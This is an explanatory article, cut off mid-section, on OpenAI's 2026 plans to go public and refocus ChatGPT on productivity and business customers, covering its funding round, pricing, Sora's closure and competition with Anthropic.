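# OpenAI's 2026 plan to go public and make ChatGPT a tool for work

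## OpenAI and ChatGPT at the start of 2026

OpenAI is a company in San Francisco that develops artificial intelligence and sells access to it. Its main product is ChatGPT, a program that answers questions, writes and edits text, makes images and works on computer code in response to requests written in everyday language. In March 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly before the end of the year. Around the same time, OpenAI's managers were telling staff that ChatGPT had to become a tool for work.

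OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as an experiment to see what people would do with it. At first, they used it mostly in their personal lives. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) describes students working through homework, parents planning trips and people trying to understand their symptoms before seeing a doctor. The same people then started using it at work, to polish a draft before a meeting or recheck a spreadsheet. This helped OpenAI's business sales grow, partly because employers have less to teach workers who already know the product.

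Sam Altman, one of the founders, was OpenAI's chief executive in March 2026. Fidji Simo, who had run the grocery-delivery company Instacart, was chief executive of applications, in charge of products such as ChatGPT. Sarah Friar was chief financial officer. Greg Brockman, whom OpenAI lists as a co-founder, was president.

### Where the money came from

Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026) lists three personal subscriptions, priced in the US as of January at $8 a month for Go, $20 for Plus and $200 for Pro. Go allows ten times as many messages, file uploads and images as the free version. Plus adds Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and models that reason longer before answering. Pro is for the heaviest users and gives access to the most powerful model.

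Employers buy ChatGPT by the seat, which is an account for one worker. OpenAI had sold more than 7 million seats by November 2025, according to its *1 million business customers* (2025). The million in the title refers to organisations, including some that buy no seats because they only use OpenAI's models inside their own software.

In its developer business, OpenAI charges programmers to connect their apps to its models through an application programming interface (API), and the bill rises with use. For instance, the American hardware chain Lowe's uses OpenAI's models in its own app, which gives staff in more than 1,700 stores advice on customers' building projects.

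Advertising is the newest source of revenue. Simo set out the plan in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), which includes a mock-up of a labelled ad for hot sauce below an answer about Mexican dinner-party recipes. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on the free and Go tiers. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads the user has responded to. OpenAI promised that advertisers would not see the chats and that ads would not alter the answers.

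Consumers still brought in more of OpenAI's revenue than businesses did. At the end of March, OpenAI (2026) said enterprise customers accounted for more than 40% of revenue and that it expected their share to match that of consumers by the end of the year.

### Users, computing and revenue

OpenAI measures its audience in weekly active users, the people who use a product at least once in a given week, whether or not they pay. Someone who asks ChatGPT for one recipe a week counts the same as a programmer who works with it eight hours a day. The number shows how many people the product reaches but doesn't measure how much they rely on it, which is an important limitation for a company that wants heavier use.

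The two people in that example also cost OpenAI very different amounts, because their requests use different amounts of compute. Compute is the computing capacity, mostly AI chips in data centres, that trains models and answers requests. The recipe request occupies some chips for a few seconds, while finding a fault in a large program may occupy them for far longer. Companies often state their total compute in gigawatts, a unit of electrical power, because more chips draw more power. A large nuclear plant produces about one gigawatt, according to GeekWire. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of compute in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, according to Friar.

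Long jobs of this kind are usually given to an agent, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. If a program crashes, a plain chatbot will suggest a cause, while Codex, working as an agent, can open the files, change the faulty lines, run the program again and keep going if it still crashes. Codex had 1.6 million weekly users in late February and more than 2 million a month later. That was far fewer than ChatGPT had, though OpenAI said the number had grown fivefold in three months.

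OpenAI usually quotes annualized revenue, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. When it announced in March that the advertising trial had passed $100 million a year in under six weeks, it meant that the trial was bringing in a little over $8 million a month. The whole company was bringing in $2 billion a month in March, or $24 billion annualized. When a company is growing fast, its annualized revenue is higher than its actual sales over the past year, but it loses that advantage if sales stall or shrink.

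Friar gives annualized revenue of $2 billion for 2023, $6 billion for 2024 and more than $20 billion for 2025, or roughly $10 billion per gigawatt of computing capacity in each year. Friar concludes that revenue follows compute, and that OpenAI would have won customers faster with more chips. This may be true, but three years of figures can't show whether more compute brought in revenue or the reverse, since a company with more paying customers can also afford to rent more chips.

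### The code red of December 2025

At the beginning of December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" that moved people and computing toward ChatGPT and away from other projects. He was responding to Google, which had released Gemini 3 in mid-November and put it into its search engine on the first day. The model did well in tests of mathematics, coding and work with images. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) adds that Gemini had reached 650 million monthly users in October, and that Altman had already warned staff to expect "rough vibes". Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier.

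OpenAI was then reporting 800 million weekly users. The gap between the two products was wider than it looks from those numbers, because a monthly count also includes people who skip a week or two. OpenAI was more likely worried about the trend than the current gap. Google could place its assistant in front of billions of people who already used its other products, and Anthropic, another rival, was by some figures ahead of OpenAI in sales to businesses.

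Altman sent his memo on 1 December. OpenAI did not publish it, so accounts of its contents come from reporters who saw it or spoke to people who had. The fullest is the Wall Street Journal's, which Becker's Hospital Review relays in *OpenAI’s ‘code red’ forces slowdown in health AI agents*. Altman wanted ChatGPT to be faster and more reliable, to adapt better to each user and to answer a wider range of questions. To free people for this, OpenAI would delay advertising, agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant named Pulse. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), which draws on one person's recollection of the memo, Altman calls for a "surge" without saying exactly which improvements come first.

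The aims on the Journal's list would help anyone who used ChatGPT, at home or at work. Advertising was on the other list, although it was the most obvious way to make money from the hundreds of millions of people who used ChatGPT for free. For at least a few weeks, OpenAI put the quality of the free product ahead of income from it.

Simo confirmed the code red ten days later, at the launch of a new model, GPT-5.2. She told reporters that the company uses a code red to "marshal resources in one particular area" and to make clear what can wait. OpenAI must have had a working version of GPT-5.2 before Altman wrote the memo. Simo said the model had been in the works for many months and that the code red had merely helped with its release, and Kahn reported in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (2025) that outside customers had been trying it for several weeks. Fortune (2025)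 credited the model to the code red, writing that the blitz seemed to be paying off, but the dates do not fit that account very well.

The threat may also have been smaller than it first seemed. On the day of the launch, Reuters reported, Altman told CNBC that Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's numbers less than the company had feared and that he expected to end the code red by January. Altman had good reason to sound calm, but the advertising work did resume quickly. OpenAI announced its plan for ads on 16 January and began showing them ten weeks after the memo.

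### The figures of February and the funding round

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI reported in *Scaling AI for everyone* that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly active users, more than 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users. The last figure counts people with paid accounts at work, not companies.

ChatGPT had gained about 100 million weekly users since the autumn, which RTÉ noted was fewer than OpenAI had forecast. The share of users who pay matters more for the company's finances, and at most about one weekly user in eighteen was paying for a personal plan. OpenAI said January and February were on course to be its best months yet for new subscribers.

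The same announcement included $110 billion of new investment: $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from the chip maker Nvidia and $30 billion from SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. OpenAI needed the money because it was spending more than it earned, mainly on compute. Investors provided it because they expected the company to grow. A person familiar with the matter gave Fortune (2026) a forecast that revenue would pass $280 billion in 2030.

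On 31 March OpenAI closed the round at $122 billion. That total includes the earlier $110 billion, and The Next Web's *OpenAI closes record $122 billion round at $852 billion valuation* (2026) attributes the other $12 billion to a broader group of investors. Microsoft, already a large shareholder, and many investment funds took part. OpenAI also let private individuals invest through their banks for the first time, raising more than $3 billion from them.

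In February, investors agreed to value OpenAI at $730 billion before their investment, the "pre-money" valuation. Adding the $122 billion of new capital gives $852 billion, the "post-money" valuation that OpenAI announced in March. About three months earlier, at the time of the code red, the Associated Press (2025) had put the company's value at $500 billion.

Much of this money was committed but would be paid later. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) sets out three payments of $10 billion each, in April, July and October 2026, which would bring its stake to about 13%. The money buys shares in OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. OpenAI would also spend some of the money with the companies that invested it. It agreed to use two gigawatts of Amazon's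 own AI chips and added $100 billion over eight years to its existing commitment to buy Amazon's cloud services. It also announced plans with Nvidia for another five gigawatts of computing.

Amazon would pay $15 billion of its part at the start. The other $35 billion would fall due if OpenAI moved toward an initial public offering or reached a certain milestone, which Amazon blacked out in the copy of the agreement it filed with the US securities regulator.

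An initial public offering, or IPO, is the first sale of a company's shares to the public, after which they trade on an exchange. For example, if a bakery chain has a million shares, it might create 200,000 more and sell them at $10 each. The bakery receives $2 million to open new shops, and anyone can then buy or sell its shares at the market price. OpenAI's investors had negotiated a price privately with the company, and in early 2026 they could not sell their shares on an exchange.

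The agreement required Amazon to buy all its remaining OpenAI shares once OpenAI had confidentially filed its first IPO papers and notified Amazon, without waiting for the IPO itself. Amazon had until four weeks after the notice or five business days after the papers became public, whichever was later, though it could pay sooner. By 31 July 2026, it had invested the full $50 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*.

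## What OpenAI told its staff in March 2026, and what was reported

In the second week of March 2026, while OpenAI was still completing its funding round, Fidji Simo told staff at an all-hands meeting that side projects were distracting the company from its main business. The Wall Street Journal reported on the meeting on 16 March, and CNBC did so the next day. On 19 March the Journal reported on a memo in which Simo explained why OpenAI would merge several of its applications. Simo responded to that report on X the same day.

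The Journal, CNBC and The Information all reported that the meeting had taken place the week before, which means the week of 9 March. The Information, a technology news site, also had the story on Monday night, in a column that appears under the heading *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Some later accounts date the meeting to 16 March, but that is the date of the Journal's article. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026), published on 25 March, dates Simo's remarks to "last week", which is a week too late.

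### What Simo said at the meeting

The Journal's article described a plan to refocus OpenAI on coding and business customers. *OpenAI's Dilemma*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, reprints parts of the article, including the line that other outlets repeated most: "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests." Side quests are optional video game tasks that do not advance the main story. Simo put productivity first, saying OpenAI had to "nail productivity in general and particularly productivity on the business front".

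Simo did not name the side quests in her reported remarks. The Journal gave examples from 2025, and The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas browser into a single* (2026) lists them as the Sora video generator, the Atlas web browser, a device designed with the former Apple executive Jony Ive, and shopping features in ChatGPT. Altman had once compared pursuing such projects to betting on a series of startups inside OpenAI.

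Current and former employees told the Journal about the drawbacks. Computing capacity often moved between teams at the last minute. The Sora team belonged to the research division, even though it was responsible for one of OpenAI's best-known consumer products. The Sora app reached number one in Apple's App Store after its September launch but soon lost momentum.

Anthropic had launched fewer products and stayed out of image and video generation. It concentrated on programmers and businesses, and did well with Claude Code, a coding agent, and Claude Cowork, an agent for other office work. Simo told staff that Anthropic's gains should be a "wake-up call", according to Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*.

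PYMNTS's *OpenAI Targets Q4 IPO as ChatGPT Pivots to Enterprise Applications* summarises what CNBC also reported about ChatGPT. Simo said OpenAI was "orienting aggressively" toward high-productivity uses. She said OpenAI would turn its customers, by then more than 900 million people a week, into high-compute users by "transforming ChatGPT into a productivity tool".

A high-compute user is someone whose tasks use a lot of computing, such as long coding or research jobs, so OpenAI can charge them more. For example, a shop owner might have ChatGPT read two hundred supplier contracts and build a spreadsheet of the renewal dates. This may save a week of work, which makes a higher price easier to accept.

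Simo gave no deadline or target in the published remarks. It is hard to tell whether she expected most of the 900 million to start using ChatGPT this way or was only describing where she wanted to take the product.

The Journal's article alone could suggest that OpenAI was turning away from the public and toward companies. CNBC's article gives the impression that OpenAI wanted to keep its huge audience but change what people did with the product. Simo's wording is consistent with both. "Productivity in general" can include a student, a freelancer or a parent doing the family's taxes, and she put business customers first within that larger group.

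### The memo and Simo's public reply

OpenAI planned to combine ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas in a single desktop application, which it called a "superapp". Méndez and Dey (2026), in *OpenAI to Combine ChatGPT, Codex and Browser into One Superapp*, quote the memo, in which Simo told staff that "we were spreading our efforts across too many apps and stacks". A stack is the set of programs an application needs to run. A company with three stacks may have to fix the same fault or add the same feature three times. Simo wrote that this fragmentation had been slowing OpenAI down and making it harder to reach "the quality bar we want".

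This complaint is different from the one about side quests. A company can sell to the right customers and still waste effort by building its products separately, and a merged application could be useful to people who never use ChatGPT for work. The memo is therefore stronger evidence that OpenAI wanted to simplify its products than that it wanted to give up on consumers.

People usually call the document the memo of 19 March. DesignRush's *OpenAI's 'Superapp' For Desktop* says Simo sent it to employees that day. Méndez and Dey, writing for Reuters, give a date only for OpenAI's confirmation of the Journal's report, so Simo may have sent the memo somewhat earlier.

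Accounts also differ on who would run the project. TechSpot reported that Simo would lead the superapp, with Greg Brockman assisting. Méndez and Dey cite an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that Brockman would temporarily oversee the product overhaul while Simo led the sales team. The spokesperson's version is more reliable because it came directly from the company.

Simo replied on X to someone else's post about the superapp. "Companies go through phases of exploration and phases of refocus; both are critical," she wrote, according to TechSpot. She added that when new bets start to work, as Codex was doing, a company should "double down on them and avoid distractions". In another post, reported by Quartz, she said Codex's weekly users had roughly quadrupled since January.

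At the staff meeting, Simo spoke of distractions and a competitor's success. On X she was gentler, describing the earlier experiments as a necessary phase and giving the success of Codex as the reason to focus. Both explanations can be true, because a fast-growing product is a natural place to put resources when a rival is ahead. But her public explanation left out the pressure from Anthropic, and without the leaks from the meeting, readers could easily mistake the change for a purely voluntary one.

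### How reliable the accounts are

The direct quotations are the strongest evidence. CNBC had a partial transcript of the meeting, and the Journal had reviewed Simo's remarks. On the first day there was little to check them against. Reuters' *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business* (2026) said the agency could not verify the Journal's report, and a later version by its reporter Arámburo noted that OpenAI had declined to comment to Reuters. Many other outlets carried the remarks in the following days, but they mostly took them from the Journal or CNBC, so their coverage adds little corroboration.

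In April, a New York Times article, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted as *High-wire act*, quoted Simo telling employees, "We really have to nail productivity." The Times attributed the sentence to internal messages that someone relayed to the paper. Simo may have repeated the phrase in writing, or the Times may have been describing the same remarks loosely. Either way, the article is a more useful check because the Times had its own source for the words.

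Simo's published remarks are only a handful of sentences from a company-wide meeting. They are good evidence that she wanted more productivity and fewer distractions. But even if they are quoted correctly, she may have qualified a point or named an exception in a sentence that was left out, so they don't show that she had nothing to say about private users.

Reporters' paraphrases deserve less confidence. For example, sources differ on who said "do everything all at once". In the passage that MBI Deep Dives reprints, the Journal uses the phrase to describe a strategy that OpenAI's executives had come to see as a mistake, but doesn't say whose words they were. Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s new main quest is an old one* (2026) includes it in its account of what Simo told the meeting. *Code red*, from the Israeli outlet Calcalist, presents a similar sentence as a quotation from senior company officials.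 The phrase may well accurately describe what the executives thought, but the evidence for who said it is weak.

PYMNTS and Axios both say OpenAI was pausing "all" side quests. Simo's quoted remarks do not include the word "all", and it does not fit the Journal's report that the company had not yet chosen what to cut. Axios also credits CNBC with the side quests remark, which the other accounts attribute to the Journal.

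Another exaggeration came from a paraphrase that was later presented as a quotation. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Pivoting to a Focus on Business and Productivity Only*, a rather mocking article, summed up the new strategy in the reporter's own words as a focus on business and productivity "to the exclusion of all else". MobileSyrup's *OpenAI to refocus on just business, productivity* then quoted those words as something OpenAI's top executives had told their staff. Nothing in Simo's published remarks goes that far, and OpenAI was still testing advertisements in ChatGPT, a business that depends on people who use the free and cheap versions.

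The IPO date has the weakest support. CNBC attributed it to one unnamed source, who said that OpenAI could hold its IPO by the fourth quarter of 2026 and that the timing could change. According to Fortune (2026), the Journal had already reported in January that OpenAI was preparing for a listing in the same quarter, including by holding informal talks with banks and hiring finance executives.

CNBC covered the IPO and the productivity plan in the same article, but PYMNTS attributes the remarks about productivity to the transcript and the IPO date to the unnamed source. The published quotations do not show Simo telling staff that ChatGPT had to change because of the listing, although a company that wants to sell shares does have a motive to find customers who pay more.

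### The remark about a code red

Accounts of the meeting differ on whether Simo wanted another code red, the kind of company-wide alarm Altman had declared in December. In The Decoder's account, she said OpenAI was "very much acting as if it's a code red" and that "declaring codes for everything makes a ton of sense".

The Decoder cut off the start of Simo's second sentence. Calcalist and Tangermann's *Panicked OpenAI Execs Cutting Projects as Walls Close In* both print it in full: "I don't think necessarily declaring codes for everything makes a ton of sense." She thought the situation was urgent and that people were already treating it that way, but she saw little use in declaring a formal alarm for every problem.

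This fits her explanation in December that a code red is for one area at a time. If managers declare codes for everything, staff can no longer use them to decide what to put first.

Several other accounts are incomplete rather than wrong. Quartz quotes only her first sentence, and the Times says she described the situation as a code red. Tech Brew writes that she "reiterated" a code red status, which could suggest that she renewed Altman's order. Tangermann prints the full quotation but jokes that the warning lights had been blinking for three months straight, though Fortune (2025) reported that the plan in December was to end the code red in late January.

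Some accounts also present the December pauses as decisions made in March. For example, Altman announced the delay to advertising in his December memo, as Fortune reported that month. By the March meeting, OpenAI had been showing ads for about a month.

### What OpenAI had not yet decided

Simo told staff that Altman and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, were looking at which areas to give less priority, and that they expected to announce the changes in the coming weeks. The Times later reported that Altman, Simo and Sarah Friar had reviewed the company's projects, and did not mention Chen. Both accounts may be right, since the Times was describing several months of work rather than one meeting.

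Meanwhile, journalists guessed at what OpenAI would cut. Tech Brew's list of possible side quests included Sora, Atlas, ChatGPT Health, the devices Ive was designing and an "adult mode" for sexual conversations. It pointed out that OpenAI was still going ahead with adult mode despite technical problems and internal disagreement. Altman quickly denied a rumour that he might close the hardware operation.

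The Information had reported, about two weeks before its column on the meeting, that OpenAI was giving up plans to sell goods directly inside ChatGPT. The meeting therefore cannot have started every cut that people later associated with it.

According to the first articles, OpenAI planned to drop the separate Sora app but keep its video generation by moving it into ChatGPT. On 24 March, eight days after the Journal's report, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Axios reported that the company also said it would not support video generation in ChatGPT.

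## The case for making ChatGPT a tool for work

After OpenAI closed Sora, its executives had to explain why its chips and engineers were better used on tools for work. Greg Brockman gave his reasons in an April podcast interview with Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. Denise Dresser, who had been chief revenue officer for about 90 days, made the pitch to businesses on 8 April. Sarah Friar had already given much of the financial reasoning in January.

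The executives' case is roughly that most ChatGPT users pay nothing, but people and companies will pay more for a finished piece of work than for an answer, and agents can now do such work. They also expect people who know ChatGPT from home to bring it to their jobs. OpenAI doesn't have enough compute for everything it could build, so they argue that it should use its chips where they earn the most. None of the executives set out the case in quite this order, but Simo's aim of turning ChatGPT's users into high-compute users draws on all these points.

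### The arithmetic of free users

According to OpenAI's February figures, 5.6% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users paid for a personal plan. The Miami Herald, citing the Financial Times, puts the share lower, at about 4%, which would be 36 million people.

ChatGPT brought in little money per user. At the end of March, OpenAI's annualized revenue was $24 billion, and less than 60% of that came from consumers. That is at most $16 a year for each of ChatGPT's 900 million users.

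Moving a small share of users from the free version of ChatGPT to a paid plan would noticeably increase OpenAI's revenue. One percent of weekly users is 9 million people, and the table shows how much revenue they would add if they switched.

| Monthly price | Added revenue per year | Compared with $24 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $8 (Go) | $0.9 billion | 4% |
| $20 (Plus) | $2.2 billion | 9% |
| $100 (Pro, from April) | $10.8 billion | 45% |
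| $200 (Pro) | $21.6 billion | 90% |

The last row is far-fetched because it would take nearly one new $200 subscriber for every five or six people who already paid for any personal plan, and most of them had presumably chosen a cheaper one. These figures are also sales, not profits, and people on the expensive plans use much more compute.

Still, the table shows why OpenAI cared so much about heavy use. If a million Plus subscribers moved up to the $100 plan, OpenAI would take in another $960 million a year, as much as if four million free users bought Plus. Codex seemed a promising source of this revenue because a larger share of its users paid than of ChatGPT's, according to people familiar with the matter cited in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Plans ChatGPT Overhaul For Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO*.

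### Why finished work might be worth more

Friar believes OpenAI's income should grow with the value customers get from its models. She expects this to lead eventually to "outcome-based pricing", in which a customer pays for a result, such as a drug discovery, instead of access.

Ordinary chat fits the principle badly. Someone who wants a recipe can get a decent one from a fairly simple model and gains little from a smarter one. At the launch of a model named Astra later in 2026, Brockman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that chat was "not necessarily aligned with more intelligent models", especially for people who use it in place of a search engine. By contrast, each improvement in the model lets an agent take on longer and harder jobs. A company that spends billions on better models therefore has a strong reason to look for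 customers with hard problems.

Brockman thought the models had become good enough around December 2025, when new releases went from handling about 20% of a person's tasks to about 80%. His favourite test was a website that had taken him months to build when he was learning to program. During 2025 a model needed about four hours and several rounds of instructions to build it, and in December a model did it from one request. The percentages are an impression rather than a measurement, and Brockman was speaking mainly from experience with software, where failures are usually easy to see.

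Dresser's main example is an agent that OpenAI's own sales team uses to research companies that have made contact, score them against a set of criteria, write to the promising ones and update the customer database. *The next phase of enterprise AI* (Dresser, 2026) calls the gap between what models can do and what people use them for a "capability overhang". *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar* (Estrada, 2026) reported that Friar spoke in January of a "mismatch" between AI's abilities and the value companies were getting.

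OpenAI treats this gap as an opportunity, but it is also a reason for caution. If the models could already do far more than people asked of them, ability alone had not been enough to create heavy users. OpenAI had learned this from the agent mode it launched in ChatGPT in 2025, which reportedly lost most of its users because nobody knew what it was for, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy to focus on coding tools*. Brockman told Kantrowitz that Codex was still hard to use for anyone but software engineers. A newcomer might give up during setup because of an error message that any programmer would know how to fix.

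### The example of Anthropic

The best evidence that customers would pay for agents came from a competitor. Anthropic opened Claude Code to the general public in May 2025. By 12 February 2026, Claude Code's annualized revenue was more than $2.5 billion, according to Anthropic (2026), over double the figure at the start of the year. Enterprise customers accounted for over half of that revenue, and business subscriptions had quadrupled in about six weeks.

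Cowork, Anthropic's agent for other office work, followed in January 2026. Customers could add any of eleven plugins to prepare it for a particular job, such as sales, law or finance. When Simo spoke of a wake-up call in March, OpenAI's rival had already expanded from coding to other work.

Anthropic's total annualized revenue in February was $14 billion. More than 500 customers were spending at a rate of over $1 million a year, up from a dozen two years earlier. Growth then sped up further. In *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle*, an analysis for the research firm Sacra, Asplund estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to about $30 billion in March 2026, while OpenAI's rose from $20 billion at the end of 2025 to $25 billion in February.

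These totals do not show which company was larger, because the companies count revenue differently. When Microsoft resells OpenAI's models, OpenAI leaves Microsoft's share out of its revenue. Asplund estimates that OpenAI's figure would be about $35 billion on a basis closer to Anthropic's. But the difference in growth is much too big for accounting to explain.

It is unclear how much of Anthropic's success OpenAI could copy. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made up only about 18% of its revenue in February, and the company had concentrated on developers and businesses for years. Its success is good evidence that organisations will pay large sums for work done by AI, but much weaker evidence that hundreds of millions of people who use a chatbot for free can become customers of that kind.

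OpenAI had a partial answer in Codex. Brockman admitted that OpenAI had fallen behind in coding because it trained models to win programming competitions and paid too little attention to the messy code at real companies. A team began working on the problem in mid-2025, and by April Brockman considered OpenAI "caught up". Asplund estimates that Codex had 5% as many users as Claude Code in September 2025 and 40% as many in January.

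Codex passed 2 million weekly users in March and reached 3 million by 8 April, in line with the growth of more than 70% a month that OpenAI reported at the end of March. It reached 4 million before the end of April, according to Asplund.

That was fast, but 3 million people is only a third of one percent of 900 million. OpenAI was also paying for some of the growth. It offered business customers $100 in credits for each new Codex-only team member, up to $500 a team. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new $100 ChatGPT Pro plan targets Claude Max* (2026) also describes a promotion that temporarily doubled the Codex allowance on the new plan. A programmer who already paid for Plus added nothing to OpenAI's revenue by using Codex, unless they then needed a bigger plan.

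### Why heavy users need a different price

Under a flat subscription, customers who use ChatGPT more cost OpenAI more but pay the same. Suppose one Plus subscriber asks short questions that cost OpenAI $5 a month to answer, and another runs agents that cost $60. Each pays $20, so OpenAI makes $15 a month on the first and loses $40 on the second. If OpenAI persuades the first to become a high-compute user like the second, its $15 monthly profit becomes a $40 loss.

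If OpenAI charged each user one and a half times what they cost to serve, the light user would pay $7.50 and the heavy user $90, leaving profits of $2.50 and $30. More use would then mean more profit, as long as the price of each unit stayed above its cost. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the cost of serving a heavy subscriber, but the example illustrates why Simo's plan depended on pricing as much as on the product.

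OpenAI chose the $20 price without agents in mind. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in an interview quoted by Willison (2025) that demand kept crashing the service and OpenAI needed to launch subscriptions quickly. He posted a four-question pricing survey on Discord, a chat platform, and the company settled on $20. In March 2026 he compared an unlimited AI plan to an unlimited electricity plan and said it "just doesn't make sense", according to The CSR Journal's *Will ChatGPT Get Expensive?*.

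A company can also protect itself with usage limits. OpenAI's plans had them, but the most expensive plan gave the heaviest users the best deal. The $200 plan allowed 20 times as much use as Plus for ten times the price, 9to5Mac reported in April, so a subscriber who used the full allowance paid half as much per unit as a Plus subscriber who did the same. The $100 plan allowed five times as much use as Plus for five times the price, so it offered no such discount once the launch promotion ended.

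On 2 April, OpenAI began offering companies Codex-only seats with no fixed fee. Teams paid only by the token, a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes. OpenAI's *Codex now offers pay-as-you-go pricing for teams* (2026) also announced that the annual-plan price of a standard ChatGPT Business seat would fall from $25 to $20. A business could give everyone a cheap account and pay more only for the people whose agents did a lot of work.

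Customers don't always want usage-based pricing, because a flat fee is easier to budget for and an agent left running can produce a very large bill. Axios' *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value* (2026) mentions an executive who oversaw an accidental Claude bill of half a billion dollars in one month. Altman said cost was the second biggest problem customers raised with him, after the difficulty of using AI in their organisations.

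Friar advised comparing the bill with the value of the completed work. This is reasonable when a company can measure that value, as it might with a repaired program or a processed invoice, but the value of a strategy memo is harder to measure. Axios points out that OpenAI has an interest in drawing attention away from the price, because its models are among the most expensive.

OpenAI eventually combined the two methods. It stopped selling new pay-as-you-go Codex seats on Business plans on 24 June, though existing seats continued. By the autumn, eligible Pro subscribers could buy credits after using up their monthly allowance, according to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. Their bill was predictable unless they used more than the allowance and bought credits.

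### Where scarce chips earn the most

Friar called compute "the scarcest resource in AI". Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI's top two priorities were a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, and that the company did not have enough compute even for those. He said OpenAI was choosing applications that would help one another and dropping the rest, and he rejected the idea that it was moving from consumers to businesses.

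Chip shortages are a more pressing problem for AI companies than for most consumer internet businesses. A social network can add users cheaply, as Axios notes, but every ChatGPT answer uses expensive hardware. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Sees 'Vertical Wall of Demand' for Products* (2026), Friar called demand a "vertical wall", though she was responding to concerns that OpenAI had missed internal targets and had a reason to emphasize demand.

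This reasoning made Sora an obvious candidate for closure. Asplund says it was costing $15 million a day, or about $5.5 billion a year. Its models also belonged to what Brockman called "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT models behind ChatGPT and Codex, so work on one did little to improve the other. Usefulness at work was evidently not the only test, though. OpenAI kept image generation, which is popular with private users, because it runs on the GPT technology.

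The argument is weaker when the choice is between long agent jobs and short chats. An agent's user may pay ten times as much as another user but use twenty times the compute, as the $200 plan allowed. The relevant measure is revenue per unit of compute, and a quick answer with an advertisement below it could conceivably do well on that. OpenAI said in March that wider enterprise use raises this figure, but it gave no breakdown by product.

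Friar's totals show little sign of such a rise through the end of 2025. Annualized revenue stayed near $10 billion per gigawatt for three years, while OpenAI added business customers and more capable models. The totals include the chips that train models, so an improvement in the chips that serve customers might not show up in them. Still, OpenAI's claim that work would make its computing more profitable was an expectation it had not yet demonstrated in public.

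### From home to the office

OpenAI's biggest advantage over Anthropic was its audience. In March ChatGPT had six times as many monthly web visits and mobile sessions as the next largest AI app. OpenAI called this consumer scale "the front door for enterprise usage". Dresser said employees "already know how to work with" ChatGPT, which "reduces rollout friction" when a company introduces it.

This plausibly describes what happens after a purchase, but the employer decides what to buy and may care about quite different things.

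Dresser says customers she met complained about AI tools that do not work together. They wanted agents that could use internal systems and outside data, under proper permissions and controls. OpenAI sells a platform called Frontier for this purpose, and planning a holiday with ChatGPT does not teach people to use it. Most home use may also do little to prepare people for office work, since OpenAI-backed research found that more than 70% of queries had nothing to do with work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI CFO teases new money-making plans as AI giant targets 'practical adoption'*.

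Anthropic is the hardest case to reconcile with the theory, because it had a far smaller consumer audience than OpenAI and still won business customers faster. Anthropic says its customers often begin with one use, such as Claude Code, and then extend it across the organisation, so the habit that leads to further sales begins at work. It also sold Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where many companies already had accounts. The Next Web's *OpenAI's CFO told staff it will go public in 2027, or sooner* reported that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI on revenue by August.

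Programmers, at least, seem to choose mainly by quality and availability. Asplund describes them returning to OpenAI in the spring, after heavy demand had slowed Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and tightened its usage limits, and while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was doing better in coding tests. Customers who switch this easily can also leave OpenAI again. The research firm Forrester found that 47% of US adults online used ChatGPT, but it advises readers not to "lock in just yet" in the full title of *OpenAI's Proposed IPO Opens a Trifecta of Opportunities For Them*.

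Familiarity with ChatGPT at home may still help OpenAI sell it to companies. OpenAI's paid workplace accounts grew from 7 million to 9 million between November and February, while its home audience was also growing. A proper test would compare companies whose staff already used ChatGPT at home with similar companies whose staff did not, and see which bought it. User totals and lists of well-known customers can't separate the effect of home use from the effect of a good model or a good sales team.

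Brockman was less certain than Dresser about the audience. When Stratechery asked whether a huge consumer success had distracted OpenAI from business customers, he conceded "some truth" in the view that the company had been late to agents. He called ChatGPT's users, by then about a billion, an "investment" that would pay off as models improved, and said OpenAI would have to help them learn new uses.

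## The case for keeping ChatGPT a product for everyone

The opposing view is that ChatGPT's users are already very valuable to OpenAI, even if they never learn to use it for work. Hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT about recipes, homework and their health. No rival chatbot has as large an audience, and advertisers will pay to reach it. On this view, OpenAI should improve the everyday product and earn money from what people already do with it.

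### What people use ChatGPT for

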